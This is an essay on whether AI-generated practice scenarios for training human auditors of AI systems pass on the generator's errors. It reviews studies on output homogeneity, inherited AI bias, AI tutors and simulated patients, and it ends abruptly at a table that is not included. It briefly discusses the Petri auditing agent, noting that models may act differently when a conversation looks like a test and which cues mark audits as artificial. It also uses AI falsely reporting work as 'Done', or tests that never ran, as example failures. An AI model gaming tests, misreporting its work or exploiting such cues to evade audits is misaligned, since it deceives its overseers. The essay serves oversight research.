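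Here p is the share of raters who prefer A, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose A is a scenario about tests that never ran, B is one about a push to the wrong copy of a project, and the model was equally likely to write either before training. If 60% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, the odds of the model writing A rather than B become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. It then writes A about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B.

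Real training involves many more than two outputs, and the effect varies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports that some models, on some data, produce more variety than the human writing they are meant to match. Still, repetition is easy to see in the fiction models write. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives the example of Elara and Elias, names that models often reuse for characters.

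Models from different companies overlap in their open-ended writing, as they do in their errors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

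*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores make the convergence look stronger than it is. Two answers to the same request will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. One metaphor may compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short sentences about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither team had a usable set of human answers for comparison, and people also reuse ideas, such as the comparison of time to a river, which dates from antiquity.

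Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the ideas in 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and found that 80.5% used a river. The rest were varied but rare, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered a list of metaphors instead of one. This suggests that a training team could take the easy precaution of asking for long lists of failure types, keeping the unusual ones and then requesting each case separately. Ruggiano and colleagues found that chatbots wrote fuller cases when asked for one at a time.

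### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

A study of Petri is closer to AI auditing than the medical work is. Petri is an open-source AI agent that audits another model by playing the user in a long conversation and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Models may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test, so researchers want these conversations to look real. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to make them more realistic by giving Petri a second model that imitates real users' messages.

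The team ran ten audits on each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A judge model then compared each audit with a real conversation and picked the one it rated as real. If the audits were indistinguishable from real conversations, the judge would be wrong half the time. With the new tool, it mistook the audits' opening messages for real ones 47% of the time, up from 23%. The tool did not make whole transcripts more convincing.

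The judge's written reasoning helps to explain why. With the tool, it cited unrealistic user behaviour less often (7% of cases, down from 21%), but it still cited harmful subject matter and a story that developed too neatly. When the judge mistook a real conversation for an audit, its reasoning often mentioned the harmful subject but rarely a neat story. A neat story is therefore the better sign that a conversation is artificial, and a trainee who learned to expect a failure at the end of a steady escalation would have learned an artefact of the generated cases.

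The judge was a model, so the study can't show that people use this cue. But the transcription professionals who recognised synthetic meetings did so partly from the meetings' structure. A team that checks scenarios for realism should have reviewers read whole transcripts, since a transcript can be unrealistic even if each message is convincing.

### Better prompts and real source cases

Careless prompting may not fully explain these faults. Zouakia and colleagues found that most studies used fairly simple prompts, but Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, used a more careful one. They told five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to match the real racial distribution of each disease and avoid stereotypes. Every model's cases still differed significantly from the real distribution for all ten diseases. The study had no comparison set of cases written under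 ordinary instructions, so we can't tell whether the prompt reduced the skew.

A model may fail to follow the right proportions even when it can state them. Research cited in *Sample What You Say* (2026) found that models could describe a distribution correctly and still keep giving the same answer when asked to draw from it. Supplying the usual frequencies did work for MacNeil and colleagues' coding errors. A team that tries this should count how often each kind of failure appears in the finished scenarios before using them.

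It is safer to have an ordinary program pick the type of failure according to fixed proportions and leave only the writing to the model. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) describes cases built from preset distributions in this way, but warns that they still carry the models' stylistic habits.

Templates can also keep the details varied. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a model filled in blanks in templates for harmful requests. In one set, it filled each blank an average of 4.9 times and gave an average of 4.8 different answers. Repetition therefore isn't inevitable, but a template about tests that never ran will only produce scenarios about that problem, however varied the details.

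Asking for originality has a similar limit. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unusual metaphors, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not detectably rise. Such a prompt may spread practice cases more evenly over the failures the generator already suggests without adding new ones.

Once someone notices a gap, a specific request can fill it. In a project described in *AI-supported case-based learning in medical education* (2026), researchers found stereotypes in ChatGPT's cases and added cultural, religious and economic details to make them more inclusive. But designers may not think of the most useful request. The software in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) can include rare diseases, but the paper lists cases in which the doctor's first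 impression proves wrong as a future improvement. Auditors need plenty of practice with misleading first impressions, such as a false "Done".

Real cases are a better starting point, although they can lose variety when they are turned into scenarios. In *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) began with 50,000 records from a German medical advice service. They sorted similar records into 514 groups, built one representative case for each, and had GPT-4.1 turn the fixed facts into prose. The cases covered 101 of the 121 symptoms in the records, and each of the 20 missing symptoms occurred in fewer than 0.5% of the records.

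Women made up 57% of the original patients but about 71% of the representative cases, after weighting for the size of each group. Women were the majority in most of the groups, including many where the symptoms had nothing to do with sex, so the representative patient was usually a woman. Any method that picks the most typical case from each group can exaggerate a majority like this. The language model did not cause the gap, because the facts were settled before it wrote anything.

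Seidel and colleagues protected some rare emergencies by keeping even small groups of cases if every case in the group was an emergency. An audit course could do the same for rare but serious failures. However, the German service records everyone who gets in touch, whereas a log of AI incidents contains only the failures that somebody noticed, so scenarios based on such a log would leave out the failures that auditors already miss.

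### Whether trainees learn the faults

Counting the faults in a set of cases doesn't show what trainees learn from them. A pharmacy student might forget an invented trial result, look it up and find that it is false, or repeat it years later. Farrag and colleagues measured satisfaction instead of learning, and they held a session afterwards to correct clinical errors. The session protected the students, but it also meant the study couldn't show which errors would have lasted.

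Gaps in the practice cases are equally hard to interpret, because someone who has practised only on cases of men with heart failure may still recognise it in a woman if the signs are similar enough. Neither Docking and colleagues nor Krieger and colleagues tested learners, so their figures describe the cases a student would see but not what the student would later miss. To establish that people pick up a machine's errors, researchers have to expose them to those errors and then test their judgement without the machine.

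## Laboratory experiments on whether people take over a machine's errors

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used an invented disease and a simulated AI to test whether people keep making a machine's errors after they stop receiving its help.

### Wrong advice on one kind of sample

Participants looked at pictures of made-up tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had the disease. For half the participants, a majority of dark cells meant "positive" and a majority of light cells meant "negative". The rule was reversed for the other half. Everyone first practised on twelve samples and had to get at least five of the last six right before going on.

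One group then worked with the AI, which put a "positive" or "negative" label above each picture, while another group worked alone. The label was always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, and right for every other kind. People working alone got about 94% of the mislabeled samples right, so the mistake was visible to anyone who looked carefully.

Experiment 1 showed only that people follow such advice. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten affected samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it. In Experiment 2, 199 people recruited online classified 60 samples with or without the AI, and then everyone classified 25 more without it. The assisted group got 35% of the affected samples wrong with the AI and 18% wrong after it was switched off. The unassisted group got 6% and 5% wrong in the same two phases. In Experiment 3, 197 people worked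 both with and without the AI, with one group starting with it and the other finishing with it. Those who started with it got 37% of the affected samples wrong with the AI and 33% wrong without it.

Vicente and Matute don't say what share of the AI's effect persisted, but a rough calculation is possible from their averages. Take the assisted group's error rate after the AI was gone, subtract the unassisted group's rate, and divide by the same difference while the AI was on:

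Experiment 2: (18 − 5) / (35 − 6) = 13/29, or about 45%

Experiment 3: (33 − 7) / (37 − 7) = 26/30, or about 87%

The second figure is less certain because the comparison group in Experiment 3 had the AI's advice in the second half, so its 7% error rate comes from the first half. It is also unclear why the two figures differ so much. The AI in Experiment 3 was actually less reliable overall, with ten wrong labels out of 40 instead of ten out of 60.

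These averages probably hide large differences between people. After the AI was switched off in Experiment 2, the error rate averaged 18%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so many participants must have made few or none of these errors while some made a lot. An audit course could therefore have a good average result and still produce a few auditors who had thoroughly learned the generator's mistake.

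The errors also spread to samples on which the AI had never given advice. Both experiments included five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule couldn't classify. In Experiment 2, people who had worked with the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of its mistake, compared with 43% for the unassisted group. In Experiment 3, the figures were 74% and 53%. Similarly, an audit trainee who has learned from a faulty scenario that a push to the wrong copy of a project is fine might also start to accept a push to the wrong branch.

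Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In Experiment 2, 58% of the assisted group said afterwards that they had noticed some, as did 81% of participants in Experiment 3. Yet across both groups in the second half of Experiment 3, about 35% of answers on the affected samples were wrong. Even if the 19% who had noticed no mistakes got every affected sample wrong, participants who had noticed some must have made the rest of these errors.

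Doing the task alone first did not make people better at resisting bad advice later, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. Their error rate rose from 7% alone to 37% with the AI, the same as for people who had the AI from the start. This is discouraging for course designers who hope to protect trainees by starting them on reliable cases. But these participants never went back to working alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether early practice would have helped them stop making the error once the AI was gone.

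Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, found the effect again among 86 medical students, who did the same task, half with the AI and half without. The assisted students made more errors on the affected samples, both while they had the AI and after it was removed. The disease was still invented, so the students could not use their medical knowledge to check the advice.

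The statistical evidence in this replication is weaker than it looks. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out that the replication's tests treated each answer as independent, although every student gave many answers. Forty-three students who each classify five samples don't provide 215 separate pieces of evidence, because a student who has adopted the wrong rule will probably get all five wrong. The training also did some good as well as harm. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that the assisted students were later slightly more accurate on some cases where the AI had been right.

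### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested the simplest remedy in three more experiments. In the first, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a group that read the warning but received no advice from the AI. The table gives error rates on the affected samples, averaged across the two versions of the task for Experiment 2.

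| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | AI, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | AI, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI, warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI, warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

In every experiment the warned group made fewer errors, but the evidence that warnings stop people from repeating the AI's mistakes once it is gone is mixed. In Experiment 1, the groups did not differ significantly after the AI was removed. The only significant difference came late in the assisted phase, between participants told "20% wrong" and those told nothing. Experiment 2 gives the strongest support, because the warned group made about half as many errors as the unwarned group in both phases.

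In Experiment 3, the warning made little difference while the AI was on, and warned people still made far more errors than those who had no AI. In the unassisted phase, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had the AI. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning worked, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, and the warned group's error rate was still more than twice that of the group that never had the AI. By the same calculation as before, about 58% of the AI's effect persisted without the warning and 32% with it. This difference is encouraging but could be partly chance.

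The warnings had no detectable effect on how people classified the ambiguous samples. A general warning may make people more suspicious of the advice in front of them without helping them recognise a rule they have already absorbed. In Experiment 1, the students who had been told nothing estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet they followed its mistakes the most. An auditor who knows that one in six scenarios is faulty still has to identify the faulty ones.

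### Learning or a slow return of attention

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remain. People may have learned a false rule, or they may need time to start looking carefully again after several minutes of reading labels instead of examining tissue. Such inattention would probably pass before a trainee's first real audit, but a false rule could last.

If slow attention caused the errors, they should fade with practice. In Experiment 3 of the 2023 study, people classified ten affected samples after losing the AI's help, and their error rate didn't fall significantly between the first five and the last five. The spread of errors to ambiguous samples also suggests learning, as Vicente and Matute argue.

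The pattern of errors on other samples is stronger evidence. Pictures with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones have the same margin between the colours as the affected 40/60 samples, so inattentive people should have got many of those wrong too. They got only 2% wrong in the unassisted phase of Experiment 2 and 1% in Experiment 3, compared with 18% and 33% of the affected ones. The affected samples probably weren't just harder to see correctly, because when the researchers moved the AI's mistake to the 60/40 samples in the last two warning experiments, people's errors moved with it. In the third warning experiment, unwarned participants who no longer had the AI's help got 24% of the 60/40 samples wrong and only 6% of the 40/60 ones.

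People seem to have shifted the point at which they called a sample positive. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues observe that the AI's mistake amounts to such a shift, which would also explain the answers on the ambiguous samples. Both explanations may be partly true, since people may fall back on a learned habit mostly when they aren't concentrating.

Losing help can also reduce effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments in which people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant and then had to continue alone. In one experiment, the comparison group lost a sidebar of worked solutions at the same point, so both groups were interrupted. The unassisted groups in the tissue experiments lost nothing, so some of the difference between groups could come from the interruption itself. However, lower effort alone wouldn't explain why the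 errors were concentrated on one kind of sample.

Another way to rule out copying is to have people answer before they see the machine's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. A first group of people classified 53% of the sets as more sad. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this slight tendency and classified 65% as more sad.

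New participants then did the task with this AI. On each trial they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Before working with the AI, they had called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad. By the last block of trials, 61% of their first answers were "sad". Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. Attention can't easily explain this result, because everyone had to judge each set before seeing another answer. But participants saw the AI's answers throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how long the habit would last without them.

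A second task gives a better idea of the size of the effect. People estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, then saw an algorithm's estimate, which was too high by 25 points on average. Their own average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7, and reached about 5 in a longer follow-up, so they took on only a small part of the algorithm's error. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence. Asking trainees whether a generator has affected their judgement is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

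### Evidence from a hospital and from forecasters

Outside the laboratory, Kwong and colleagues described a nurse practitioner who came to anticipate an AI model's predictions without using them to treat patients. Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner, oversaw the model, which assessed kidney ultrasounds for blockages, according to *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, an account from SickKids, the children's hospital where she works. The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers observe a model's output but keep it out of decisions about care. Over three years, the share of children with the condition whom Rickard sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%.

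The hospital's researchers call this induced belief revision. They consider it beneficial in this case but warn that it could also do harm. It is the only case here in which the effect of exposure may have lasted for years. But it involves one clinician, who was gaining experience throughout, and there was no similar clinician without the model for comparison. The researchers also say that collecting and labelling data can change a clinician's judgement even without exposure to a model's predictions, so the model may not account for all of the change.

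By contrast, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that the correlation between human forecasters' mistakes and models' mistakes fell from 0.87 before the release of ChatGPT to −0.28 after it. If people had widely taken over chatbots' errors, the correlation should have risen. The mix of questions may also have changed, so this is only weak evidence that they did not.

The high correlation before the release is just as important, because models learn from human writing, and a person and a model can make the same mistake without either having learned it from the other. A trainee who agrees with a faulty scenario may already have held the wrong view. Any study of inherited errors in auditors would therefore need to test every participant's judgement before and after training.

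### Whether a wrong answer key would teach more than wrong advice

The tissue experiments are short and simple. In the warning study, the online sessions took about 14 minutes, and the unassisted test followed immediately. The participants were students or online volunteers, and most of the evidence that errors persist after the AI is removed comes from one task and one group of collaborators. Professional auditors know more about their subject and can often check a claim against a log, which should help protect them from adopting the AI's errors. But they rarely have a rule as clear as "more dark cells than light". Trainees who depend on the course to learn what counts as a failure are less able to recognize a wrong lesson.

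The AI's mistakes were also unusually easy to see. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes hiring experiments in which people closely followed a moderately biased system's racial preferences and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Those experiments don't show what people did without the system, but they suggest that a subtle mistake in a practice scenario would meet less resistance than an absurd one.

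The greatest difference is in how the machine's judgement reaches the person. A label above a picture is advice that the participant can compare with the evidence and ignore, whereas an answer key marks the trainee's decision right or wrong after it is made. There are good reasons to expect a wrong key to influence people more than a wrong label. In the practice round of the warning experiments, participants learned after each of the first six samples whether they were right, and had to correct any mistake before continuing. Together with the written rule, this feedback was enough for nearly perfect performance on most samples. People also learn more from a source they respect. When Glickman and Sharot presented the AI's judgements of faces as another person's, participants called 55% of the sets sad by the end, compared with 61% when the judgements were presented as an AI's. A key that a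 course presents as correct might have more authority than an AI or another person.

On the other hand, a trainee who must answer first has at least examined the case, and may object when the answer key contradicts the evidence. In the dots experiment, where people also answered first, they took over only a little of the machine's error. But the researchers had presented its estimates as an algorithm's opinion, and participants lost no marks for disagreeing.

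A study by Cabitza and Vicente, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, comes closer to the question. It gave 289 medical students AI advice alone, advice with a statement of the AI's confidence, or advice followed by feedback on whether they and the AI had been right. Some cases depended on a diagnostic rule that nobody had explained. When the students later worked without the AI, their accuracy on these cases varied with the kind of support they had received, particularly with whether it had included feedback. Cabitza and Vicente took this as evidence of learning, but the correct answer in all these cases was "positive", so a student could score well by saying "positive" more often. The feedback in this study was also correct, whereas the danger in an AI-generated course is that the feedback may be wrong.

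Scenarios can also teach through the examples they contain, without any advice or answer key. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. The pictures appeared three at a time for a second and a half, and nobody told participants the pictures were typical. Afterwards participants chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%, while a group that had looked at abstract patterns showed no increase. This is the nearest laboratory parallel to a coverage gap. It suggests that forty scenarios about tests that never ran could change which failures an auditor expects to find, even if every answer in the key is correct.

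An experiment on wrong answer keys would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could put the same mistake into three versions of a course, presenting it as advice before the trainee answers, as an AI's opinion afterwards, or as the official correct answer. They would test everyone on new cases without the AI, once immediately and again some weeks later. The later test would help distinguish a learned rule from a temporary lapse of attention.

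## Teaching trials with AI tutors and simulated patients

The participants in the tissue experiments already knew the rule when the machine began to mislead them. People who learn from an AI tutor usually don't know the subject yet, so they are more like trainee auditors. Trials of these tutors have measured what learners can do afterwards, often on tests that the AI did not write. The average results vary widely, and the best are impressive. Far fewer trials have tracked how a tutor's errors affect learners.

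### How much people learn from AI tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The pupils worked through short mathematics units on Eedi's platform. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered one of three kinds of help, chosen at random. These were a pre-written hint, an online chat with a human tutor, or an online chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Seventeen expert tutors checked every message the model drafted, and edited or replaced it where necessary before the pupil saw it. The model's instructions included the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so the model didn't have to diagnose the mistake itself.

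On a second attempt at the same question, 93.0% of pupils who had chatted with LearnLM got it right, compared with 91.2% of those who had chatted with a human tutor and 65.4% of those who had seen a hint. The first question of the next unit was a harder test because it covered a new topic and pupils answered it before getting any help. After LearnLM tutoring, 66.2% got it right, compared with 60.7% after human tutoring and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors may be chance, since the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The questions came from Eedi's units, not from the model.

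LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors later identified only five factual errors in them. They found these by reviewing the 926 messages they had edited or rewritten during the trial, so the count probably leaves out any error that a tutor overlooked and approved. Pupils presumably saw none of the five errors. The trial is good evidence for an AI tutor when an expert reads every message, but it is little help in judging what a pupil learns from an AI tutor's mistake.

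Three of the five supervising tutors whom the researchers interviewed said that LearnLM's drafts had improved their own teaching. One had previously tried to identify a pupil's misconception herself, and now asked pupils why they had chosen their answer. An expert who reviews hundreds of generated audit scenarios will also learn from them, and could come to think that the failures the generator usually produces are the typical ones.

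Chatbots without this supervision make more mistakes. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up, and found incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations. LearnLM's 0.1% is a rate per message, which is bound to be lower than a rate per conversation. But half of the *EduWild* conversations had seven messages or fewer, so the way of counting explains only part of the difference.

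A university trial produced a much larger gain. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 Harvard physics students studied one topic with an AI tutor and another in a class built around solving problems in groups. The median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. The researchers had written step-by-step solutions into the tutor's instructions to prevent mistakes, so the result depended on human experts even though no one checked the tutor's messages as it sent them.

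Gains are smaller on standardised tests, which are further removed from the tutor. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. Khanmigo raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely students' scores vary) a year. Khan Academy's exercises without generative AI achieve about 0.10 with the same amount of use, and human tutoring achieves 0.32. Part of the problem was that students used Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

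AI help can raise practice scores while lowering test scores, as Bastani and colleagues (2025) found with high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it but scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. Students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems but, as Asher and colleagues note, did no better on the test than students who had practised with a textbook and notes.

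Ordinary ChatGPT solved only about half of the problems in that experiment correctly, whereas the researchers had given the hint version the right solutions. Some of the difference in test scores could therefore come from wrong information and some from students copying answers instead of thinking, and the overall scores can't separate these causes. They still show that a training team shouldn't judge a course by how well trainees do on practice scenarios with a model's help.

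In an experiment published in November 2026, Asher and colleagues built a tutor to help people correct their mistakes. They recruited 400 adults who could not yet turn a description of a fence into an equation. After each attempt, one group saw the correct equation, a second also saw a general explanation, and a third also saw a model's explanation of their error. A fourth group had to chat with a model that led them to the answer by asking questions. These participants corrected 64% of their errors during the chat. On later questions that matched the practice, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had received explanations, although their session took nearly twice as long. The researchers had predicted that the chat would not help.

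The tutor had the correct equation throughout, so the experiment tested a teaching method rather than the model's knowledge of the subject. Neither kind of explanation reliably improved on showing people the right answer. If audit training works similarly, much of what trainees learn comes from the answer key, and a team with limited time should check the key before polishing the explanations.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

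Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the subject. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university, gives the main figures. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems with the chatbot and could also use a textbook and search engines. A button under every answer let them report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

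Despite this, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered the errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% of the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, but scores this low make it unlikely that many did.

These scores come from the practice session, so they don't show how long the false ideas lasted. Li, Song and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed learning, though their design was only partly experimental. The drop was also larger because they compared scores only on topics where the chatbot was wrong. An average over a whole statistics course would have fallen much less.

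A model's natural errors can also cluster in a few topics. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, eight of the model's comments confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with unordered nominal ones. Students taught by such a model could earn good marks overall and still learn the same mistaken idea about ordinal variables.

An AI grader that marks answers incorrectly is closer to an audit course with a wrong answer key than an AI tutor that makes false statements in its explanations. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied programming students who had to explain in plain English what a piece of code did. An AI grader marked their answers, and the students then answered slightly altered versions of the same problems. The researchers couldn't control who would write a wrong answer, so they used statistical methods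 to estimate how the grader's mistakes had affected the second round.

When the grader marked a wrong answer as right, the student's later answers were worse. The screen always showed sample answers and a labelled diagram that students could have used to spot the error, but many skimmed or skipped them because they had been told they were right. Some also seemed unwilling to accept that an answer was wrong once the grader had approved it.

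Marking a right answer as wrong did less consistent harm than approving a wrong one. It lowered later results among students who did the task as a survey, but not among those who did it in an interview, where they had to explain their thinking. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that explaining protected them. A course could have trainees explain their verdicts aloud before seeing the answer key, although the interviews did not prevent harm when the grader approved a wrong answer.

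Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) report a more reassuring result in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems and randomly assigned them to receive accurate feedback, feedback that was wrong half the time, feedback that was always wrong, or no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than those who got none, but they were also more confused and spent longer on the task. The researchers think these learners noticed the errors and worked harder as a result.

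Wrong feedback may still do harm. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not show a significant gain, and an answer key with occasional errors is more like that group's feedback than like feedback that is always wrong, which learners can recognize as unreliable. The experiment also used the same questions before and after the feedback, so it was a weak test of whether people could apply what they had learned to a new case. Earlier research cited by Li, Hsu and colleagues suggests that inaccurate feedback can have lasting effects, since people who had received it did not start learning as soon as the feedback became accurate.

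### Whether knowledge of the subject protects learners

The three experiments differ on how prior knowledge changes the effect of a tutor's errors. In the statistics experiment, participants who knew less beforehand lost more when the chatbot was wrong. Stevens News reports that some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which does not help a beginner. In the programming course, the stronger students were less likely to notice that the grader had wrongly approved an answer, and their results fell further. In the mathematics experiment, learners with more knowledge were better at judging whether feedback was accurate, but Steinbach and colleagues detected no difference in how the feedback affected their learning.

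The type of error may explain the disagreement. Knowing statistics gives someone a reason to question a false statement about it, but a person who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to question a grader that agrees. Li, Hsu and colleagues offer overconfidence as a possible cause of the stronger students' losses. In an audit course, experienced programmers might recognise an invented rule about how a tool works, yet accept an answer key that matches their existing habit of trusting any job that passes its tests.

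Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students until they have learned the basics. That fits the statistics results, but in the tissue experiments, practising alone first did not make people any better at resisting bad advice. The suggestion would also be hard to follow in an audit course whose introductory lessons are built on generated scenarios.

Changing how the chatbot writes has helped a little. In a further experiment, reported in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that people noticed more logical errors when the answers were shorter, but did not consult other sources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, people adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

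General warnings may have even less effect on people who are already cautious. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which warnings about fallibility made no meaningful difference to how medical students used feedback presented as ChatGPT's. The students were already giving the feedback less weight than people usually give to advice, so the warnings had little reliance to reduce.

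### What simulation training achieves in medicine

Medical schools used simulated cases long before language models existed, and they have measured the results more thoroughly than any other field that resembles auditing. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies of training with mannequins and other simulators. Compared with no training, simulation improved knowledge scores by an average of 1.2 standard deviations, trainees' behavior with real patients by about 0.8, and patient outcomes by 0.5.

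The three figures come from different sets of studies, so they don't show how much one group's gain shrinks between the classroom and the ward, but they still give a reason to be careful with test scores. If audit training follows the same pattern, a course will look more effective on its own final test than in its graduates' work. Comparing simulation with no training also overstates its value, because most kinds of teaching would be better than none.

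A later review, *Virtual Patient Simulations in Health Professions Education* (Kononowicz, Woodham and colleagues, 2019), made the more demanding comparison of computer-based patients with traditional teaching. The simulated patients improved skills by 0.9 standard deviations more, but the difference in knowledge was only 0.11, which could be chance. Practice with cases seems most useful for learning skills, and finding faults in a transcript is a skill. But people wrote nearly all the material in these older simulations, so the reviews measure the value of practice and can't show whether a language model's cases would be as good.

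### Trials of AI-played patients

*Knowledge Acquisition, Case Discussion, and Engagement in Health Professional Students* (Borckardt, Henninger-Borckardt and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-played patients with written cases. After watching a short video about pain treatment, students in medicine, nursing and related subjects either read three cases or interviewed three patients played by GPT-4o. The interview group answered 79% of the questions about the cases correctly, compared with 64% for the reading group. The interview group also improved more on an eight-question knowledge test.

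The researchers wrote the patients' histories, the test results, the correct answers and the final test, so the model only had to convey facts that people had already chosen. The researchers acknowledge that the gain may have nothing to do with AI, because interviewing someone is more active than reading. Of the 74 students who enrolled, 58 finished. Two of the researchers founded the company that sells the software.

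A smaller British trial had a similar result. The review *AI-supported case-based learning in medical education* describes a randomised pilot in which second-year medical students who practised with ChatGPT-based patients averaged 58.0 on quizzes, compared with 49.8 for students taught as usual. The review's summary does not identify who wrote the cases, the answer key or the quizzes, so it is unclear how much of the content came from the model.

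It matters who marks the test as well as who writes it. In another study from the same review, GPT-4o and a panel of experts scored medical students' work on cases. GPT-4o gave an average score of 82.2%, while the experts gave 70.3%. A course that used such a model to mark its tests could report a 12-point improvement even if no one had learned more.

*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026) tested AI as a reference rather than as a simulated patient. Forty-one final-year students in Finland worked in eight teams through 18 emergencies, practising on mannequins and simple models. Four of the teams could consult ChatGPT-4o mini. The researchers wrote the scenarios, the questions and the quiz that students took four weeks later.

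Teams with access to the chatbot did not decide more accurately or more quickly than teams without it, and the later quiz showed no significant difference between them. Facilitators saw some of the teams with the chatbot fall silent and read the laptop instead of discussing the case. The students wrote to the chatbot in Finnish, which may have made its answers worse, and the model was small even for its time.

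In *Development and pilot evaluation of a large language model-based clinical simulation system* (Maimaris, Tedino and colleagues, 2026), AI both wrote the cases and played the patients. To create a random case, the software prompts a model for 100 one-sentence ideas, picks one at random and has the model write it up in full. This is a practical version of asking for a long list of failures before writing any scenario. An experienced gastroenterologist found no medical errors in the final 20 cases. Six trainee specialists rated the system's educational value 4.57 out of 5, higher than its accuracy or realism, but the pilot did not test whether they learned anything from it.

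The table shows who supplied the content in these studies and in one on simulated consultations.

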